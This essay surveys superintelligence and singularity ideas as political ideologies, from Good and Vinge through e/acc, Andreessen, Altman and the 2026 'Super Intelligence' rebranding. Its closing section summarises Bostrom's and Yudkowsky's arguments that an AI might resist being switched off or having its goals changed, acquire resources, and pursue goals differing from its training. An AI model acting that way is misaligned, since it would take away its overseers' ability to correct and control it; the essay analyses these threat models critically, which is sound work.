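# Superintelligence and the singularity as political ideologies in public debate

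## What superintelligence and the singularity mean, and when a prediction becomes an ideology

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task. The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to foresee. In most accounts, superintelligent machines cause the singularity, but the two claims are separate because a person can expect machines cleverer than any human and still think that societies will absorb them gradually. Mathematicians, engineers and science-fiction writers developed both ideas in the second half of the twentieth century. People have since founded institutes, funded campaigns and lobbied for and against laws based on these ideas, and the same prediction now appears in political programmes that contradict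 one another.

### The first statements

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than its makers could, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the twentieth century ended. He added that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

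The weak point in Good's argument is his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If design problems get harder faster than each new designer gets better, the improvements taper off.

The word "singularity" reached a wide audience through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced it to a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He saw several routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge compared the change to the difference between animals and humans. Animals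 adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind running such simulations at much higher speed would be roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals. He called the event a singularity because he expected human models of the future to stop working at that point.

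Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off early in the twenty-first century, and greater-than-human intelligence would never arrive. Because Vinge gave dates and described how his claim could fail, it was a forecast in the ordinary sense, however people later used it.

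The inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from intelligence to the pace of technological change. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a future period in which this change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He cited a set of exponential trends as evidence, and in his model the rate of progress doubled every decade. Ten doublings multiply a rate by 1,024, which is why he expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. He thought humans would merge with their machines instead of falling behind them.

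So "singularity" can mean a feedback loop in machine design, a limit to human understanding or a very steep curve. Evidence that computer hardware is improving more slowly weakens Kurzweil's case but does little to weaken Good's. The Singularity Institute, a research group founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this distinction. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and did not expect steady gains in hardware to solve it.

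### Believers who took a name

Some people who accepted the prediction began to organise around it as early as March 1999, when an announcement headed *LIST: Singularitarians* opened a restricted mailing list to people who shared "the common goal of reaching the Singularity". Members were to pool their time, brains, influence and money. The list was for specific efforts and immediate choices, and debate about the Singularity itself was off-topic.

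Less than a year later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who helped to found the Singularity Institute, gave the group something close to a platform in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000). Under an older definition, a Singularitarian only had to advocate the idea that technology will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky redefined the term to mean someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". He called such people "the partisans of the Singularity" and graded their commitment at 25 per cent for helping when a chance comes up, 50 per cent for looking for chances, and 80 per cent for planning to create them.

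He said openly that the Principles were meant to add cohesion to the community, make it possible to say "Singularitarians think", and to some extent shape the members themselves. They also set limits on who counted as a Singularitarian. A person who wanted to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind was a "posthumanist" instead, much as someone who wants liberty only for himself is no libertarian. Anyone who expected the Singularity to come about by mystical means was a "poser". There was also an enemy, the Luddites, whom he described as universally despised among people who shared his outlook.

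In the most political passage, on what he called Nonsuppression, Yudkowsky opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, even though he expected it to lead inevitably to a short war across the whole planet. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. He also thought that for every enthusiast who loves one technology and fears another, there is probably one with the opposite tastes, and that if each tries to suppress what he fears, they will spend their strength sabotaging one another. Nor could anyone know whether the forbidden research would be necessary for something good. Finally, he warned that a law against nanotechnology would make it easier to pass laws against AI. This last argument is coalition politics, because he was judging a safety law partly by how it would affect the movement's other causes.

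Yudkowsky also wrote that the Principles were not articles of faith, that nobody had authority over other Singularitarians, and that he would put no ideology above intelligence. These disclaimers matter. The movement was also tiny, and by his own account its activism might for the moment consist of waiting for something to do. Still, the Principles define membership, name opponents and take a position on legislation, which is much of what a party programme does.

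Kurzweil used "singularitarian" more loosely, for someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life, which requires no activism. *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, credits Mark Plus with coining the term and records that some people came to use it for anyone who predicts a singularity. Yudkowsky joked that the activists might rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". In a later introduction to his work, he complained that "Singularity" had picked up unsavoury connotations and advised readers to forget the word.

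These people came from transhumanism, a wider movement which holds that humans can and should use technology to become more than human. Its internal politics help test the idea that the forecast implies a particular politics. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) describes a libertarian wing centred on the Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More co-founded in California. More's circle held that free markets create order and that the state stifles it, and one of its five original principles was "Spontaneous Order". In an online poll of extropians in early 2002, 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or anarchist. On average, respondents expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017. The respondents were volunteers on an email list, so the figures describe a subculture and are weak evidence about technologists in general.

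Hughes argued that the forecast fit the politics because a Singularity that arrives by itself, like the Second Coming, requires no collective action, which suits people who distrust collective action. This explanation fits some believers better than others. Yudkowsky traced his own movement back through "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" to libertarian science fiction, as Hughes would expect, but he had redefined the believer as a person who acts.

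European transhumanists were less attached to the free market, and in 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association to accommodate more varied politics. Hughes wanted a democratic transhumanism that would use government to make new technologies safe and fairly shared. In an essay for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he co-founded), he wrote that the left had turned against technology and that market libertarians were prominent among those who took up the utopian hopes it had once held. The libertarian magazine *Reason* replied that he was adding old-fashioned social democracy to a movement that had no need of it. Hughes took part in this dispute as well as writing its history, but the dispute itself is good evidence for a remark he quoted from the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, that transhumanism has no fixed political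 niche and that people attach it to the views they already hold.

### Two senses of ideology

Calling any of this an ideology can mean two different things. In the descriptive sense, an ideology is a connected set of beliefs and values that guides political action. Liberalism and socialism are both ideologies in this sense, whether or not they are true. Hughes described his own views this way when he told an interviewer for the IEET that he and his allies had been defining an "ideological position" joining social-democratic values to transhuman possibilities.

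In the critical sense, which goes back to Marx and Engels, an ideology is a set of beliefs that is widespread because it serves power and hides that it does so. The word is an accusation in this sense, and hardly anyone applies it to their own beliefs. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders come close to this usage in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), where they urged readers to recognise "the ideologies driving what we are being told" about AI.

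The descriptive and critical senses of "ideology" need different proof. For the descriptive sense, it is enough to show that the beliefs, values and line on legislation in the *Singularitarian Principles* form a coherent whole. The critical sense requires showing that the belief spread because it suited the powerful, and that it conceals this. On a restricted mailing list in 1999, there were few powerful interests for the belief to serve. The critics who coined the acronym TESCREAL, for seven movements that include transhumanism and singularitarianism, are mainly concerned with what happened after companies and wealthy donors adopted the ideas.

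An ideology also differs from an opinion and from a political identity. Suppose an engineer thinks superintelligence will more likely than not arrive by 2040. That is an opinion, and a decade of disappointing systems could change it without affecting much else she believes. She has an ideology if the forecast is tied to her convictions about progress, the state and who should hold power, so that giving it up would mean revising those too. She has a political identity if she feels that belonging to a group is part of who she is, feels warmth towards its members and distrust of outsiders, and takes evidence against the forecast as a setback for her side.

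Vinge's paper contains an opinion and a good deal of argument for it, but no group to join. The *Principles* have all three. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* also has all three, in a milder form. It offers "an integrated set of views" on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work), and its writer's business card includes the word "singularitarian". Old manifestos can't show how many people outside these circles hold such an identity; that would take surveys.

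### Forecast, evaluation and prescription

A typical position on superintelligence has three parts. The forecast is a claim about what will happen, for instance that superintelligence will arrive within a few decades. The evaluation is a judgement on whether that would be good or bad. The prescription is a course of action, such as racing to build it, slowing down, banning it, or ignoring the matter.

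People often conflate predicting superintelligence with judging it good or wanting to build it, but the early texts show that these are only loosely connected. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", combining a forecast with a call to hurry. Vinge shared the forecast and thought the aftermath could be "pretty bad", possibly including human extinction, but he did not propose a ban. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He wanted to influence the starting conditions instead, and favoured research that uses computers to strengthen human intelligence. In 2000, Yudkowsky went further, writing that even if everyone somehow knew that superintelligence would exterminate humanity, building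 it might be a goal worth sharing, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

Vinge's case shows a premise that the three-part split can obscure. He and a present-day supporter of a ban may agree that superintelligence is coming and could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether a ban can work, which is a question about governments and rivalry rather than computers.

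The grid below sets two forecasts against three prescriptions.

| | Build quickly | Slow down or regulate | Pass no special law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is coming** | Good in 1965; Yudkowsky in 2000 | Supporters of a pause who fear uncontrollable AI | Vinge in 1993, who thought bans futile |
| **Superintelligence is not coming, or not in any foreseeable future** | Investors who expect a profitable but ordinary technology | Campaigners against biased algorithms, surveillance and badly paid data work | Sceptics who expect the AI boom to collapse by itself |

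The people in the top row agree about the future but would oppose each other politically. Yudkowsky has held two of the positions in that row. He kept the same forecast but changed his mind about where a race would lead, and became one of the best-known advocates of a halt.

The people in the middle column think each other's forecasts are badly wrong but can still sign the same letter. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) compared two groups they called Ethics and Alignment. By reputation, the first cares about present social harms and the second about human extinction. They suggested that the groups differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control. Alignment researchers expect this to become possible eventually, while Ethics researchers consider the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. Yet both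 groups support many of the same policy proposals. Bristow and colleagues cited open letters as examples of broad collaboration, including letters that asked the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, called for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, and sought legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.

Such alliances have limits. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but also sharp criticism from researchers working on present harms, who thought it gave speculative dangers too much attention. The two groups can agree on a rule that serves both groups' aims, but they disagree over the forecast again when a measure makes sense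 only if superintelligence is near.

### Why camp labels mislead

Schneier and Sanders divided the 2023 debate over AI into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers fear an ungovernable superintelligence and speak of "safety". The reformers work on discrimination, exploitation and misinformation, and prefer the terms "ethics" or "integrity". The warriors argue from national security and economic competition, above all with China. Schneier and Sanders saw a contest over control, resources and accountability behind this vocabulary. They recommended limits on corporate power and a publicly run AI project to compete with the companies.

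The map is a helpful guide to the language of the time, and a reader who notices whether a speaker says "safety" or "security" can often guess the speaker's other views. It is less reliable as a classification because it defines the doomsayers by what they predict, the reformers mostly by whose injuries they care about, and the warriors by motive. As a result, it groups together people with opposite prescriptions. The warriors include Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom the essay describes as pushing for regulation, and the investor Reid Hoffman, whom it quotes in favour of acceleration. The essay also says that many of the doomsayers were building advanced AI at full speed. The map is not neutral either, since the essay states its agreement with the reformers and gives the doomsayers a disparaging name.

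Bristow and colleagues objected to sorting people into two camps. They listed questions on which people disagree without falling into two lines, among them whether intelligence can be quantified, whether openly released models pose a serious risk, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. They also named groups that a two-camp picture leaves out, such as open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and the accelerationist movement e/acc. They worried that when opinions settle into exclusive bundles, a process political scientists call ideological sorting, stereotyping gets easier and fewer people can vouch for the other side. In September 2024 they judged that the divide had not yet become fully partisan. They argued from published positions and did not count how many people hold each combination of views. Their argument is also in slight tension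 with their own finding that one disagreement, over uncontrollable AI, contributes to many of the others.

Adding a second axis to left and right does not necessarily help. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Alexander Thomas proposes an up/down axis, with technological utopians at the top and critics of human mastery at the bottom. Together, the two axes separate Hughes from the libertarians he argued with, since they differ on left and right but are both on the "up" side. But the up/down axis has no obvious place for a person who would welcome superintelligence in principle and wants it banned for now.

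In *What the AI debate is really about*, the commentator Matthew Yglesias (2024) argues that the most common labels in the debate are misleading for both sides. He writes that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, just as someone who wants rules for power stations is not an "electricity doomer". He also sees only a handful of true accelerationists, who want machine minds to replace humanity. Most so-called optimists, he thinks, are "superintelligence skeptics" who expect AI to be one more Silicon Valley product. They argue about it as they argued about cryptocurrency or social media, with some excited by the money and others worried about monopoly or bias.

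This was a columnist's impression from months of reading and conversation, and he gave no figures. If it is even roughly right, contrasting doom with optimism makes a disagreement about the forecast look like one about values. A sceptic who came to believe that superintelligence was near might be as frightened as any supporter of a pause. Their current cheerfulness doesn't tell us either way, because it isn't an opinion about superintelligence.

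## The case for building superintelligence quickly

Supporters of building superintelligence quickly have included the heads of large technology companies and the president of the United States. They far outnumber the people who want machine minds to replace humanity, of whom Yglesias counted only a handful. Supporters give different reasons for moving quickly. Effective accelerationists appeal to physics and argue that the universe favours more intelligence. Company founders promise cures, cheap energy and material abundance. Politicians and some founders warn against letting China build it first.

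### The argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) started on Twitter, where a user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. His company, Extropic, develops computing hardware based on thermodynamic principles and had raised $14.1 million by the time Turing Church published a sympathetic essay, *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and has paid for much of the research on AI risk.

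Beff Jezos's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that when energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself into forms that absorb the energy well and shed it as heat. Jezos infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use). He treats evolution as a special case because living things that copy themselves do this well. In his account, intelligence speeds up the process because a creature that recognises patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime. He sees firms and states as larger organisms made of many agents, and argues that market competition passes resources to those useful to civilisation as a whole. He concludes that capitalism is itself a form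 of intelligence.

He then argues that officials regulate a chaotic system using simple models and a partial view of it, and that their rules make the system less varied. He thinks this is harmful because, under Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. If two groups of firms have equal total size and grow at 2 and 6 per cent a year, average growth is 4 per cent and rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster group becomes a larger share of the whole. If every firm grew at 4 per cent, the average would not change. But "fitness" here means only the ability to multiply, so a firm that grows quickly by poisoning a river counts as fit.

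Jezos credits the idea of capitalism as an intelligence to the British philosopher Nick Land. Land's essay *Meltdown* (1994) described the Earth falling to a "technocapital singularity" in which markets and machines drive each other beyond anyone's control. Jezos uses the same phrase for the end point that e/acc wants to reach sooner. Land expected nothing human to survive. Jezos sounds more cheerful and promises a growing civilisation that spreads to the stars, but that civilisation need not be human. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he calls himself a post-humanist. He doesn't worry about unconscious machines because he assumes that consciousness appears once intelligence is great enough and that "zombie" minds would lose out in competition.

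The physics doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places the premise at the core of the movement. The fluctuation theorem that Jezos cites compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards. A process that produces 10 units of entropy (measured in Boltzmann's constant) is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as its reverse. This explains why broken eggs don't reassemble, but it doesn't establish whether a future full of intelligent machines is more probable than one full of bacteria, because neither future is the other running backwards. England's formula for comparing different outcomes depends partly on how easily matter can reach each one.

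Jezos also changes his account of what the universe favours, from entropy near the start of the post to "utility" by the end. The two are different, since a forest fire produces entropy very quickly but is of little use to anyone. Even if the universe did have such a tendency, that would be no reason to help it along. One reader made this point under the post by imagining a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because her body will nourish the soil.

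The argument about regulators does not depend on the thermodynamics. It is close to the "Spontaneous Order" of the extropians in the 1990s, and people who have left e/acc still make it. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who has dropped the label, defended a version in Liron Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with a supporter of restraint. Narayanan expects AI systems to be improving themselves within a year, yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" because many AIs will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single one can take control of the future. He also gives a 5 per cent chance that every human body will have been replaced with silicon by then, which many people would call doom. The two men largely agree about how fast the technology is moving, and such agreement has led some critics to say that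 accelerationists and their opponents share one worldview.

### The argument from abundance

The best-known statement of the second argument is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist. He argued that growth comes from population, natural resources or technology, and that only technology can keep supplying it. He believed that intelligence drives technology and energy powers it, so he wanted people to use each to produce more of the other without limit. He listed Jezos and Land among his "patron saints", but he promised lower prices, better medicine and higher living standards for human beings.

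Andreessen argued that slowing AI causes deaths, and that a death AI would have prevented is a form of murder. As a rough illustration, about 60 million people die each year, so if a one-year delay held back treatments that would have saved 1 per cent of them, 600,000 more people would die. With about 8 billion people alive, hurrying would cancel that gain on average if it raised the chance of everyone dying by about one in 13,000. Andreessen's argument therefore requires the danger to be almost nil as well as the benefits to be large. He treated the danger as more or less nil, and listed "existential risk" among the names of a decades-long campaign against technology.

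In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the "takeoff" had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, but that the changes to daily life would be less strange than people feared. He argued that a shortage of intelligence and energy had long limited human progress. He expected both to become abundant in the 2030s, and the cost of intelligence to eventually fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses. He proposed first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems do what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country holds too much of it.

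Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a letter titled "Personal Superintelligence" in July 2025. He wanted to give everyone a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own aims, and contrasted this with companies that would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole. Andreessen also disliked the idea of a dole, and thought a universal basic income would turn people into zoo animals, while Altman has spent years promoting research into one. All three expect abundance but disagree about how people will get a share of it.

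### Fukuyama's objection

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an October 2025 essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligent machines will arrive, but denies that they would cause explosive economic growth. He had heard serious discussion of advanced economies growing by 10, 15 or 20 per cent a year, where 2 to 3 per cent now counts as substantial. However, he thinks humanity already has more brainpower than ever before, and that growth depends on turning ideas into real objects.

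His boldest claim is that at 10 per cent annual growth, China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and almost everything else. An economy growing at 2.5 per cent doubles in 28 years. At 10 per cent, it doubles in 7.3 years and reaches 10.8 times its original size after 25 years and 117 times after 50. If each unit of output still needed the same amount of water, no continent could supply enough.

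But output is measured in money, and people can learn to make more from less. To keep total resource use level while output grows by 10 per cent a year, the amount needed per unit has to fall by 9.1 per cent a year (1 − 1/1.1). At 2.5 per cent growth, it has to fall by only 2.4 per cent. If the faster-growing economy cut its energy use per unit by 2 per cent a year, its total energy use would still double about every nine years. Fukuyama is right that rapid growth becomes unsustainable within decades if efficiency improves slowly, but he doesn't show that it must improve slowly. China's economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1980, becoming about 17 times larger. However, it was catching up with technology that richer countries already had, and it burned several times as much coal at the end as at the beginning.

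Fukuyama also argues that engineers improve a product by building it, watching it fail and building it again, and he doubts that any machine can simulate the material world well enough to skip this. His other point is that politics can block solutions people already know. When an engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AGI could bring clean water to struggling cities, Fukuyama replied that everyone knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay for it, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and in some cities armed "water mafias" make their living from the shortage.

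Accelerationists had answers to part of this before he wrote. Andreessen and Altman both pair intelligence with energy, and Altman expects machines to do physical work too. In his scenario, people make the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and those robots could then dig up the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. Jezos looks for further resources beyond the Earth, where most free energy is. More researchers, human or artificial, can also run more trials at once, although this doesn't shorten each trial.

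Accelerationists have much less to offer on politics. Many agree that politics is the bottleneck and want to cut permits and regulation. That would help someone building a power station in Texas, but it wouldn't stop a water mafia. Altman himself made "good governance" a condition when he promised that abundant intelligence and energy could bring almost anything else. Fukuyama's objection therefore seriously weakens forecasts of 10 or 20 per cent growth, but it does less to weaken the hope of new medicines. It hardly affects the argument for building superintelligence for the sake of national power.

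### The race with China

The national argument predates the present rivalry with China. Vinge made an early version of it in 1993, when he argued against a ban. The current American version holds that leadership in AI brings economic and military power, that China will not stop, that regulation slows development, and that the world is safer with the United States in front. Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) says American leadership will promote security and "dominance across many domains". In a later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), he credited the American lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but conceded that advanced AI also brings new security problems.

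There is decent evidence that China won't stop developing AI voluntarily. Trump said that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, though this is Trump's account of a rival's position. NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* also reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangers national security. Chen called it "the main battleground for global technological competition" and worried about what foreign powers might do with it, which suggests that China is more likely to compete than to cooperate on restraint.

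Whether racing is wise depends on how its risks compare with those of slowing down. Suppose slowing down would raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points, and such a victory would be a tenth as bad as humans losing control of AI. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of losing control. Someone who fears a Chinese victory more, or loss of control less, will get a different answer. In September 2026, Altman supported a call to slow the pace of development. In remarks quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

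The strongest reason for racing also assumes that one country can win permanently. Good's intelligence explosion would make that possible, because the first country whose machines improved themselves could stay ahead for ever. The same forecast makes other people want to stop. Without an intelligence explosion or something like it, a lead of a few months would bring money and perhaps some military advantage, but the country in second place could catch up.

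### Where the arguments conflict

These arguments all favour fewer restrictions in the short run, which helps explain why their supporters can work together, but their longer-term implications differ in almost every respect.

| | Thermodynamics | Abundance | Race with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to benefit** | Intelligence, whatever it is made of | Ordinary people | The United States |
| **Who should steer** | Competing firms and communities | Companies and their users | American companies and the government |
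| **What a Chinese lead would mean** | No loss in itself if intelligence keeps growing | Cheaper goods and medicine, if China shares them | Defeat |

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls follow from the national argument, but they are the kind of central control that Jezos thinks will fail. Models that anyone can download and run create a similar conflict. They would spread abundance faster than anything else, but they would also hand American work to foreign rivals. Zuckerberg, who had long championed such models, wrote in his 2025 letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Altman's wish that no country should hold too much superintelligence is also hard to reconcile with a policy of dominance.

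Advocates of building superintelligence quickly disagree most deeply about what it will do for people. Andreessen promises benefits to people, such as patients who hope that AI will cure their diseases, while Jezos promises only that intelligence will flourish, whether or not humans are part of that future.

### How the word entered government

Trump disliked the word "artificial" before he had a replacement for it. In July 2025 he told an AI summit that the technology was "pure genius" and needed another name, according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. He raised the issue again in September 2026, during a fight over safety.

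On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. Two days later Trump posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* quotes a post in which he ranked the idea as wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Zachary Basu writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), an analysis for Axios, that the posts fit a story already popular among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. Trump's adviser David Sacks had blamed AI alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu thinks the race with China suits Trump's instincts because America is currently winning it and because data centres are physical monuments to growth.

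Trump announced a new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", at the United Nations on 22 September. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, said "artificial" made it sound fake, and added, "But we have to be careful," according to Comic Sands' *Trump Dragged After Offering Mind-Numbing Name Change For AI*. Later that week, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The United States called them a "super intelligence" dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

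On 29 September, after a lunch with technology executives, Trump signed an executive order on the name and a separate White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, lists the Accord's four commitments. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, assign an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. RedState names eight business leaders as signatories, while other outlets counted six companies. The Accord is voluntary, and RedState's writer noted that it came without standards for the auditors to apply. Christian Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vice-President J. D. Vance presented working with the companies as preferable to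 regulating them. Industry's support for the administration's position has limits. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who signed the Accord, also backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict AI rules, according to a headline collected in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift*.

In early October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on the technology and its risks. Jay Clayton, one of its leaders, argued that failing to be first increases known and unknown dangers, especially from adversaries. The group will also review existing law and discuss possible action by Congress, according to Newsbeast's Greek report *«Θα απαγορεύσουμε επίσημα τον όρο “Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη”»*. Trump also made using the term "super intelligence" a test of loyalty, at least in his posts. On 8 October he wrote that the White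 House considered anyone still saying "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", according to The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

### What happens to the meaning

In AI research, superintelligence marks a threshold that no system has clearly crossed. Trump's order drops that threshold. Its text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence, so a hospital scheduling program that legally counted as AI before the order now counts as Super Intelligence. The order's opening section praises systems that "amplify human ingenuity" but does not claim that machines outthink people. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes Simon Coghlan, who lectures in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, as saying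 that the new term exaggerates what AI can do now, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called it "just marketing".

Trump can use the word and reject the warning without contradicting himself. If he means "super" only as praise, he is not making a forecast, and the word gives no cause for fear. If he means superintelligence in the older sense, he needs a reason to think that humans will stay in control, such as the competing AIs that Narayanan cites. Trump has named himself as the safeguard. The Accord makes his position harder to interpret. It includes a request that companies ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, so someone in the White House evidently takes a modest version of the warning seriously.

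Calling all AI "super intelligence" also makes it harder to warn about superintelligence in the older sense. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of an imagined government report on the risks of super intelligence, which could be about today's chatbots or a hypothetical machine cleverer than any human. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The bill would seem to ban all AI if read using the executive branch's new term, which makes a narrow proposal easy to mock.

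For now the change applies only to the executive branch's own documents, and statutes keep the old term. According to Sky TG24's *AI in USA si chiamerà Super Intelligenza* (2026), the president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities praised in the order. He must also assess whether it should replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. Those capabilities belong to the most advanced systems, so a definition based on them could exclude much of the ordinary software that current AI laws cover.

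## The case for slowing down or stopping

Advocates of restraint want to delay superintelligence, attach conditions to it or ban it. They often agree with accelerationists about how capable machines will become but doubt that people will be able to control them. They argue that superintelligence is feasible, that its goals may not be ours, that attempts to control it may fail, and that a failure may be irreversible. Good and Vinge had worried about parts of this, but Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first work to set out the full argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave it its strongest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found.

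### The argument from loss of control

Bostrom thought superintelligence was feasible partly because brains are slow. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since billions of neurons work at once, but it suggests that human brains are nowhere near a physical limit. Bostrom also expressed Good's intelligence explosion as a formula, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort and skill put into making a system smarter, divided by the difficulty of doing so. When a system does its own research, its intelligence grows exponentially if the difficulty stays the same, but only at a steady rate if the difficulty rises in step with its intelligence. The rest of the argument doesn't require an explosion, although slow progress would give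 people more time to notice mistakes.

The step about goals starts from what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a highly intelligent machine's only goal is to make paperclips. He added that machines with very different goals would behave in similar ways, because a machine can usually achieve more of its goal if nobody switches it off or changes that goal, and if it has more computers, money and raw materials. It could therefore destroy people without malice, because they were in the way.

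In many of Bostrom's examples, instructions go wrong because a machine follows them literally. Modern systems learn from huge amounts of human writing and can usually tell what a person means by a request. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that Bostrom's core argument has "aged quite poorly".

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. Nobody writes down a modern AI's goals. Companies adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and they can't simply read its goals from those numbers. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants and produced creatures who like sweet food and sex. Humans now know what evolution favoured, but they still invent artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. A trained machine might likewise pursue something that coincided with high scores in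 training but no longer does once the machine has new options. The analogy supports the claim that this may happen better than the claim that it will, because evolution has no foresight, whereas engineers can test a model and retrain it.

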